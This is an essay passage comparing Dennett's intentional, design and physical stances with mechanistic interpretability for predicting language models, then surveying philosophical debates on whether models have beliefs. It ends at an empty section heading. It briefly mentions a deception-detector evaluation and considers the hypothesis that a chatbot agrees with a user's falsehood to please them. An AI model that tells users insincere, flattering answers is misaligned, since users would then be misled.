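# Predicting language models: attributed beliefs and desires compared with mechanistic explanation

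## Three ways to predict what a language model will do

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. People who use, build or study these systems often need to predict what they will do, and there are three broad ways to do it. Some people treat the model as an agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Others reason from how its developers built and trained it. Still others look at the computation inside the model and try to work out which steps lead to the output. These approaches require different knowledge. Their predictions often agree, but when they disagree, it is not obvious which approach to trust more.

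The distinction goes back to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three "stances" a person can take to predict any system's behavior. Much of the debate about whether AI systems have beliefs or goals still uses his terms.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stances by asking how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would start from the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the computer's reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond to typing because it isn't plugged in.

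An opponent who takes the design stance ignores the computer's materials and predicts that it will do what its program calls for. This assumes that each part of the system performs the task the design gives it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The design stance works only for designed behavior, so someone who pumps the clock full of liquid helium has to go back to physics to predict what it will do.

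By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. An opponent did better to assume that the machine would make the most rational move, given its goals and its information. This is the intentional stance, which the 1981 essay sets out as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
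3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

The predictor starts from the beliefs the system ought to have, instead of searching the system for beliefs. Dennett's working rule is to attribute to the system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief requires a special history, such as a lie from a trusted friend, and that history will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. For desires, the predictor starts with basic ones, which in people include survival, food and comfort, and adds whatever the system would see as a means to them. The predictor assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational, and revises this downward when the system makes mistakes.

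The intentional stance seldom predicts a single action. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and the stance narrows the prediction to those. It may well predict which side a politician will take in a speech, but not the exact words. This limit matters for language models because their behavior consists of exact words.

Each stance also adds an assumption that can fail. The design stance assumes that the computer works as designed, so its predictions fail when the computer malfunctions. The intentional stance also assumes that the design produces rational play, so its predictions fail both when the computer malfunctions and when a badly written program makes a blunder that a rational player would not. Dennett saw no inconsistency in switching between stances. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the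 computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

### What a language model consists of

Only a few parts of a language model matter for comparing these approaches. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes most of them. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "sat" can reflect that "cat" came just before it. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, side by side, and each head has its own way of selecting which earlier tokens to draw on. A second component, made of simple units called neurons, then processes the numbers at each position separately.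 After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks a fairly likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input, so they change with every input. Researchers looking for something like a belief about the present conversation mostly look in the activations.

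Training usually has two phases. In the first, developers give the model the beginnings of existing texts and adjust its weights, by a procedure called gradient descent, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not especially useful to talk to. In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. One common method treats the ratings as a reward, a technical term for a score that training is designed to increase.

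These facts about training support predictions from the design stance, but people often infer too much from them. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short forum essay, discusses the remark that GPT is "just a text predictor". The remark accurately describes what the first phase of training selects for, but the word "just" adds the claim that no other description of the model is worth having, and the facts about training don't establish that. Similarly, the essay argues that training a system to behave in ways that earn reward does not imply that the system has reward as its goal, or has any goal.

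### Where mechanistic accounts fit

A mechanistic account explains a model's behavior by the computations that produce it inside the trained network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the working assumptions that many researchers in this field share. They assume that the network holds the variables of its computation, called features, in its activations, and that successive layers combine features in structured circuits. They also assume that the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can understand at some level.

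A mechanistic explanation falls between the design stance and the physical stance on Dennett's scale. It is more detailed than "developers trained this to answer questions" but leaves out chips and voltages. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) locate it with a similar scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, down to each multiplication, but they mostly don't know the algorithm.

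The fit is imperfect, though, because the design stance relies on knowing what the parts are for. Engineers chose the network's general layout and training procedure, but gradient descent set the weights. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's words, "No human wrote the blueprint". The design stance can still work without a designer. Dennett applied it to hearts and kidneys, which nobody designed either, and biologists eventually found out what those organs do. The harder problem is that a trained network may not divide into parts with one function each. Individual neurons typically serve many functions that seem unrelated. Dennett did not count a diagram as a design if it carried no information about the functions of its elements, and a full list of a model's weights is such a diagram. Mechanistic research tries to identify those functions.

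A second difference is that a design-stance prediction assumes the model works as designed, whereas a mechanistic account describes what the network actually computes, including the computations that produce wrong answers. In that respect, a mechanistic account is closer to the physical stance.

### One question, several predictions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

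Someone who takes the intentional stance can predict the answer from little more than the question. The model was trained on a lot of text about American geography, so it ought to believe that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A chatbot ought to want to give its user a correct answer, so the predictor expects it to answer "Austin". The same reasoning works if the question is reworded or asked in French, but it doesn't predict whether the reply will be one word or a paragraph. If the user has asked for wrong answers only, the predictor attributes a different desire to the model and expects a different city.

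The design stance requires knowing how the model was trained. The first phase rewarded accurate continuations of texts that mention Texas and its capital many times, and the second favored responses that raters liked, which would tend to be correct ones. The design stance therefore also predicts "Austin". It further predicts that a model that has gone through only the first phase may well follow the question with more quiz questions, because such texts often continue that way. This is hard to predict by assuming that the model wants to be helpful.

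A mechanistic prediction requires access to the network and a good deal of work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this work for almost the same question at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has simply memorized the answer, Austin. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, they built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features, many of which they could label by looking at the texts that activate them. They then traced how the features influenced one another. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the output "Austin". A more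 direct route operates alongside this one.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the model produced completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a parallel sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

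Running the model is the nearest practical equivalent of the physical stance. Anyone with the weights can compute the exact probability of every next token, which no other approach offers. But the result applies only to that input and doesn't show how the model would respond to a slightly different question.

### Four questions to ask of any account

In this example, reasoning from the model's beliefs, its training or its circuits leads to the same prediction, "Austin", so a correct answer gives no reason to prefer one approach to another. Four questions that apply equally to all three are more informative.

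The first question is whether anyone made the prediction in advance. Dennett illustrates the danger with the lectern in his lecture room. We could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Much the same can happen with a chatbot, because some combination of belief and desire would make almost any output reasonable. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining these models, but a reader's comment on the essay raises a similar worry. The commenter points out that people take different intentional stances toward thermostats and humans, each with many small assumptions. If people have to fill in those assumptions for language models as they go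 along, the stance has much less predictive power than it first appears to.

Philosophers disagree about why advance prediction should count for more, a dispute described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill thought this would impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that timing itself adds nothing. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that reason is what supports the hypothesis. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests that advance prediction does matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and then predicts the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 beforehand and gets the first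 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's hundredth prediction far more, presumably because the earlier successes suggest a reliable method.

Data can support an account even when the account was fitted to them. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white ones and estimates the share that are black. The estimate comes from the draws, and the draws still support it well. How much support the data give seems to depend on how much freedom there was in fitting the account. The urn estimate involves choosing only one number, while a person who can choose both the beliefs and the desires can fit nearly anything. Mechanistic accounts have some of this freedom too, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn of "just-so stories" that give only an illusion of understanding. Lindsey and colleagues reduced the risk by settling on their labels and groupings of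 features before they measured the effects of intervening.

It also matters whether an account holds on new inputs. Every stance's predictions stop working under some change of conditions. Those based on belief attribution may fail quickly, because a few lines of text can change what a model appears to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives this as one reason why attributing beliefs to language models can be harder than attributing them to humans or animals. Another reason it gives is that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The difficulty remains when researchers look inside the model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which match internal states to everyday psychological categories are too fragile without severe behavioral tests across many contexts.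 The Dallas graph explains only one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without guaranteeing that they operate elsewhere.

Accounts also differ in how much information they need. Dennett imagines a contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can predict everything from physics. Both hear Mrs. Gardner tell her husband by telephone to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with the boss. The Earthling at once predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian must calculate an enormous number of physical interactions to reach the same prediction, down to the braking that avoids a collision at an intersection five miles away. With language models the gap is smaller but still large. The intentional prediction of "Austin" took a moment's thought, whereas the circuit-tracing method required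 a purpose-built substitute network and gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Making a prediction more easily is less of an advantage if the prediction is also vaguer, so a fair comparison has to hold the level of detail fixed.

Alan Musgrave proposed that a prediction is novel, and so has special weight, only if it does not also follow from the best available competing account. By this standard, predicting "Austin" has no special weight, but predicting "Sacramento" has some, because a model that relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin should not have changed its answer when California features replaced the Texas ones. The result counts against pure memorization but not against attributing beliefs to the model, since someone who described the intervention as making the model believe that Dallas is in California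 would also have predicted "Sacramento".

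## Does predictive success make belief talk true?

Someone who attributes beliefs to a chatbot can predict many of its answers, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot has beliefs. Sailors can navigate well by assuming, falsely, that the sun goes around the earth. Philosophers who disagree about whether language models have beliefs often agree about how the models behave. They disagree about what a belief is, and research on the inside of a model plays opposite roles in the two main views.

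### Two views of what a belief is

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains and predicts its behavior well. Dennett defends a strong version of this view in *True Believers*, where he argues that a true believer is simply a system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many situations. To believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

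Dennett denies that his view puts belief in the eye of the beholder. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. Suppose Dennett's Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. They would still miss something real, because they would not see that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would also have been ways of ordering the shares, with the same effect on the market.

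Representationalists require more than predictive success. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view, a system believes a statement only if it has an inner state that represents the statement and plays the right causal role. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, held that thinkers have a "language of thought". On this hypothesis, each belief corresponds to a brain state made of parts, much as a sentence is made of words, and physical processes carry out inferences by operating on those parts. Someone who believes that Dallas is in Texas would have a state with one part for Dallas and another for Texas.

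Dennett expects some loose version of this hypothesis to prove correct. A finite brain copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, so it presumably uses some economical system of representation, and human language is our only model of such a system. But he distinguishes the empirical claim that people's behavior contains a pattern that the intentional stance captures from the further empirical claim that a similar pattern inside the brain produces it. He thinks the first is beyond doubt and would remain true even if the second turned out to be false.

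For a representationalist, interpretability research can settle whether belief talk is true. If researchers searched a model thoroughly and found no states with the right content and causal role, the model would have no beliefs, however well belief talk predicted its answers. For an interpretationist, the same search could at most explain why belief talk works. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare interpretability to neuroscience. They point out that learning more about the brain doesn't show that people lack beliefs, and they expect the same to hold for models. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed "propositional interpretability", a program that would describe AI systems in terms of their attitudes toward statements. Representationalists and interpretationists would differ in the same way over what its results show.

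### When a pattern is real

Interpretationists need to explain when a pattern is really there. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses an image of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. He had a program print six versions with different amounts of random noise. The bars are obvious at 1% noise and invisible at 50%.

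Suppose someone wants to send one of these images. The sender can always transmit the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the image has a pattern, the sender can instead transmit the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that has no description shorter than itself. A pattern is therefore real if some description of the data, including the exceptions, is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

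The length of the list depends on how the sender writes it. Giving the position of one exception takes about ten bits, so with 90 exceptions this method would save nothing. A better code uses very short signals for dots that follow the rule and longer ones for the rare dots that break it. If a share *p* of the dots break the rule, the best such code needs on average *H(p)* bits per dot, where *H* is the binary entropy:

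*H(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At 1% noise, each dot that follows the rule takes about 0.0145 bits to encode and each exception takes 6.64, so the whole image takes about 73 bits.

| Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Share of the 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 47% |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 81% |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 100% |

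The rule also takes some bits, so at 50% noise the description is slightly longer than the image and the pattern is gone, even though the same program printed the image. At 25% noise the pattern is still real, although one dot in four breaks the rule. But the saving shrinks faster than the error rate might suggest, since a rule that is right 90% of the time still leaves nearly half of the information to send.

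A simple rule that makes some mistakes is often good enough. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a pattern. Jones uses a simple rule, expects to lose a certain share of his bets and still makes money. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works much harder for each prediction. Jones may end up just as rich by placing more bets. Scientists make a similar trade when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday calculations.

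### Mistakes in belief attribution

Belief attributions can tolerate errors in the same way. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 yes-or-no questions about geography, half of which have the answer "yes", and gets 90 wrong. Sending its answers one by one takes 900 bits. Saying that it believes the truth about geography and wants to answer correctly, and then listing its mistakes, takes 422 bits plus one sentence. By Dennett's test the attribution describes a real pattern, even if nobody knows why those 90 answers were wrong.

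However, the sentence is useful only to someone who knows geography. Manolo Martínez and a coauthor derive their own criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, a measure that allows for such background knowledge. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the data on a computer that already has certain other information. In belief attribution, that other information includes most of what the interpreter knows about the world and rational behavior, which is part of why the intentional stance seems to require so little.

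Belief attribution can pass the test without being the best description. The hypothesis that a model gives the answer most common in its training text might predict the correct answers equally well, and also predict some of the mistakes, such as popular misconceptions. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland expect neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will abandon belief talk. Dennett concedes that a full neural description would contain fewer errors, but thinks it might be so cumbersome that few would want to use it.

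Dennett also accepts that two interpretations can both describe real patterns and still disagree. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot agrees. One interpreter concludes that the chatbot now believes this, while another concludes that it still believes the capital is Canberra but wants to please the user. Their predictions for other conversations will differ, and usually one interpreter will do better. But Dennett thinks the two could do equally well in the long run while making different mistakes, and that no deeper fact would then settle which beliefs are real. A representationalist would expect something inside the model to settle the question.

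Fodor's view offers a natural explanation of why the pattern exists. As Dennett presents it, the pattern is perfectly clean inside the head, and errors of performance and observation blur it on the way out. The program made the striped images the same way, by adding noise to perfect bars. Dennett then produces similar bars by nearly the opposite process. He starts with black dots scattered most densely around five centers, with no sharp edges. The program repeatedly picks a random vertical strip of three dots and gives all three the color of the majority. Fairly sharp bars gradually appear, although no step contains a rule for drawing bars. Dennett and Churchland suspect that language has a similar effect on belief, because having to choose among separate words makes speakers' states of mind look more definite than they are. If so, the clear-cut beliefs we read into a chatbot's sentences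 may have no equally clear-cut counterparts in its activations.

### The argument from new names

Lederman and Mahowald argue from a particular ability of language models, starting with a rival view that they develop from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, that pass on what people have written. They add to this view the claim that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the combined position "bibliotechnism".

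If bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a model's text must come from human authors. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the page blew into the copier. Lederman and Mahowald argue that human text can also explain the meaning of sentences nobody has written before. A program that swaps names at random could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is still meaningful because its words and structure come from human text.

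New names are harder to explain. When asked to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state some facts, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him in the training text. In a stronger version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts and describes them. No earlier author could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist.

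Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the new names their reference:

- The people who rated the model's responses in training might do so, but models without that training probably perform the task well enough too.
- The developers might intend all the output to refer to things, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to refer to a temperature. But another team could build the same model merely to measure how probable sentences are.
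- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers are the most promising candidates. But if it were enough that readers could learn something from the output, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet weather would be using an English word.

The puzzle disappears if the model has its own intentions. On a standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for something, and a model with such intentions could do the same.

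Interpretationism makes it easier to accept that a model has intentions, because it doesn't require consciousness or any special inner state. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Saying that a falling apple wants to reach the ground has the same fault as Dennett's story about the lectern, because nobody can specify when the apple wants to fall independently of its falling. But if we attribute a desire for coffee to a person who buys some, we can predict that they won't want more after several cups but may want some again tomorrow.

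Interpretationists think language models resemble the coffee buyer more than the apple. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu does research, reads French and holds office hours. We can easily predict this by attributing to the model a belief about Lu's job, but nobody could practically derive it from the weights. Even if the model makes up the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were radically inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

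The argument from new names depends on the judgment that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for bibliotechnists who deny that it does. The model's behavior doesn't settle the question, because someone who knew only that writers usually keep using a name once they have introduced it would also predict that the model would keep calling the same man Marion Starlight. The argument therefore supports attributing intentions to the model on the grounds that they would explain what the text means, not that they predict anything a design-stance account misses.

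### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein examine the internal workings of language models. They take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that the models meet all of them.

1. Inner states must carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Researchers test this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations.
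2. The states must affect what the system does. This condition comes from Fodor, and it matters because a probe might detect information that the model never uses. Researchers therefore edit the state, as in the Dallas experiment. Such edits have also worked for grammatical number and for Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in a board game.
3. The states must influence behavior in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, which is also Fodor's condition. In one experiment, GPT-4 decided whether an object counted as a mop much as people do, giving more weight to how it was built and used than to what its maker intended.
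4. The relations among the states must mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. After seeing only examples of northerly and easterly directions in a grid, GPT-3 could correctly answer questions about southerly and westerly ones.
5. Something like evolution must have selected the states for what they do. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because those states helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as selection, even though mutations are random and gradient descent adjusts weights in the direction of better performance.

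The evidence is most direct for the first two conditions, where researchers read and edit the model's activations. The mop experiment measured only GPT-4's answers, and the researchers who ran it declined to conclude that the model had built a causal model of artifacts. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite failures of ordinary reasoning, such as learning "A is B" but not "B is A". The conditions also come in degrees, so a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent, though Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet them to a much greater extent.

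### Why belief and desire remain undecided

Meeting these conditions isn't enough for belief, since a map represents a city without believing anything about it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the belief were true, and to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. A system with beliefs and desires therefore needs fairly stable dispositions to act.

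There is some evidence that language models act as if they had beliefs and desires. In bargaining games, one version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after playing the recipient. Coding agents, language models with access to software tools, divide a task into steps, test their work and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe this in terms of what the agent believes about the code and wants to achieve. But users set the agents' goals, agents often start a session with no memory of earlier ones, and their training and instructions may favor different behavior.

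Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A small change in a question's wording can produce very different behavior. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent in a chess conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another conversation produced. This reply lets us keep attributing beliefs, but we may learn little about the next conversation from the beliefs in this one. Another reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Predictions could then carry over between conversations, but only if the interpreter could say beforehand which answers would be insincere, rather than explaining any inconsistency afterward by calling it a lie.

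Representationalists face the same problem, because an inner state that guides behavior under one wording but not another may not have the right role to count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether believing requires a model to mark statements internally as true or false and use those marks in choosing its output. They still think the matter is easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states, while the behavioral evidence is much more limited than it is for humans.

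### The lookup table

The obvious objection to interpretationism involves an enormous lookup table that stores a thoughtful person's reply to every possible conversation. A program finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. We could predict this system very well by taking the intentional stance, yet it seems wrong to say that the system believes anything.

Lederman and Mahowald discuss a simpler case, the early chatbot ELIZA. They point out that describing ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it does. This argument works for ELIZA but not for a perfect lookup table, which makes no such mistakes. Knowing that a system is a perfect table doesn't help anyone predict its next reply unless they also have the table's entries.

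The table's entries are no help as a description because they compress nothing. Dennett makes a similar point about the dot images. Sending the name "F" for the sixth image instead of its 900 bits saves nothing in general, because a system with a name for every possible 900-dot image would need names up to 900 bits long. The belief description, however, compresses the table's replies a great deal, so an interpretationist who looks only at behavior has to accept that the table has beliefs.

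Nobody could build a lookup table that covered every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible conversations of 100 tokens, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that passed Dennett's behavioral test would therefore have to produce its replies in a way that needs far less storage. Dennett argues in *True Believers* that the test severely limits what the inside of a genuine believer can be like. This makes the test good evidence about real systems, but it doesn't justify using the test to define belief, because even an impossible example can show that a definition is wrong.

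Real networks can behave like lookup tables over a limited range. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. Later in training it developed a general method and then discarded the memorized answers. An interpretationist can tell these stages apart without looking inside the network, because the earlier network fails on new sums. Looking inside explains the failure and could reveal similar failures that nobody has tested for.

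### Which inner states count

Representationalists have to say which inner states are beliefs, and their choice can determine whether they conclude that a model has any. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights could hold its standing representations, while its activations hold those it is using at the moment. A model that nobody is running could still have beliefs if weights count, but not if only activations do.

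It is also unclear how inner states get their content. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat could instead control the amount of water in a tank. The state we call "the room is too cold" would then be about water, with no change inside the device. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, its states would fit fewer and fewer other situations, until only one interpretation was practical. On this account, content depends on how the whole system connects to the world and behaves in it. Dennett concludes that an inner feature can be a representation only because it helps regulate the behavior of a system we can already predict using the intentional stance.

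If he is right, representationalists can't identify beliefs without using much of the behavioral evidence that interpretationists start from. They can reply that behavior only helps us find the state, and that the state itself makes the attribution true. This reply has force only if they choose the criterion for such a state before they look for one. They might require, for example, that a state match the model's answers to many wordings of a question, and that editing the state change both those answers and any actions that depend on them. If belief talk predicted a model well but no state in it met the criterion, Dennett would still count the model as a believer and Fodor would not.

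## Arguments that mechanistic accounts will replace mental vocabulary

Dennett and Fodor disagree about what a belief is, but both think that people have beliefs. Eliminativists think that nobody does, because beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken theory of the mind that a better theory will replace. Philosophers developed this position about humans, and some supported it with small neural networks, speculating that the brain works in a similar way. Parts of their argument apply more directly to language models than to people, because language models are neural networks.

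### What an eliminativist has to show

A better theory can replace an old one and still accept that the things the old one described exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, point out that astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but hardly anyone concludes that the planets they studied didn't exist. Physicists likewise still held that temperature exists after they explained it by the energy of moving molecules. Ramsey and colleagues call such changes "ontologically conservative". Other changes are "ontologically radical", as when physicists began to explain heat by molecular motion and decided that caloric, the fluid they had previously used to explain it, did not exist.

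Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding whether a new theory eliminates an old entity or keeps it under another name. They suggest looking in the new theory for something that could be the old entity, and eliminating the old entity if everything in the new theory seems too different. They admit that this is a judgment call. An argument for eliminating belief therefore needs evidence that everyday psychology is a poor theory and that its successor will contain nothing we could reasonably call a belief.

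### Churchland's case against everyday psychology

Churchland (1981) makes the best-known attack on everyday psychology in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He calls it "folk psychology" and argues that it is an empirical theory with its own laws. One law is that anyone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will also believe *q*, barring confusion or distraction. Another is that anyone who wants *p*, believes that doing *q* would bring it about and can do *q* will do *q*, barring conflicting desires or a preferred strategy. Churchland compares these laws, which use logical relations between statements, to the laws of physics, which use mathematical relations between numbers. Dennett's procedure for the intentional stance relies on much the same laws as folk psychology. If they make up an empirical theory, they could turn out to be false.

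Churchland grants that folk psychology predicts people's behavior remarkably well, but he thinks we overlook how much it leaves out. It tells us next to nothing about mental illness, sleep, creativity or how someone catches a fly ball on the run. It has particular trouble with learning, which it describes as storing and manipulating beliefs. Infants have to learn to do that, so the description can't explain how they begin. Churchland also thinks the theory has stopped developing. People no longer explain the wind by its anger or the moon by its jealousy, but they explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did. Finally, he argues that a good theory should fit with neighboring sciences such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology.

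Churchland himself says that the gaps in what folk psychology explains don't yet show it to be false, only superficial. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, adds that ordinary talk about belief may never have been meant to explain what it leaves out. When we say that a chatbot believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, we aren't trying to explain how gradient descent works. An eliminativist needs a case where one of folk psychology's claims is wrong.

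### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues argue that common sense takes beliefs to be separate states, each with its own meaning and each able to cause behavior. They call these assumptions "propositional modularity".

In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. This makes sense only if a person can lose one belief at a time. In another, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could lead her to go to the office, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one did.

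The same goes for inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. We normally assume that there is a fact about which he used, even if he can't remember it.

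Many older computer models of memory store each statement separately. In a semantic network, for example, each remembered statement has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, or check whether a particular search reached it.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, to show what memory without propositional modularity could look like. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a sentence coded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified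 two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight inputs and share six of them, so the two answers depend largely on the same connections. Every answer uses many weights, each of which helps with many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in some other answer.

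They then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra sentence would appear as one extra node, but Network B differs from Network A in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues also conclude from this that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur without having any weights or units in common. Common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions, but a scientist who described only the networks would have no reason to group them together.

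The widespread differences between Networks A and B don't show that the seventeenth sentence is stored throughout Network B, because two networks trained on the same 16 sentences from different random starting weights would normally differ throughout as well. It would be more informative to train Network A on the seventeenth sentence too and see how many of its other answers changed.

### A conditional argument

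Ramsey and colleagues argue that if the best models of human belief turn out to be networks of a certain kind, then there are no beliefs. They don't claim that human memory works like Network A, and they note that someone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat that as a reason to reject such networks as models of belief.

The argument applies only to networks that spread information widely over their weights, have individual hidden units that don't stand for anything in particular, and are models of thinking itself rather than of the hardware that carries it out. Without the last condition the argument would fail, because a brain could have discrete beliefs at one level of description and implement them in distributed connections at another.

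The conditional is easier to apply to language models, because they are known to be networks with widely spread information, and most of their individual neurons have no single meaning. It is still unclear whether they implement something more orderly that can't be seen in a list of weights.

### Where a belief might be hidden

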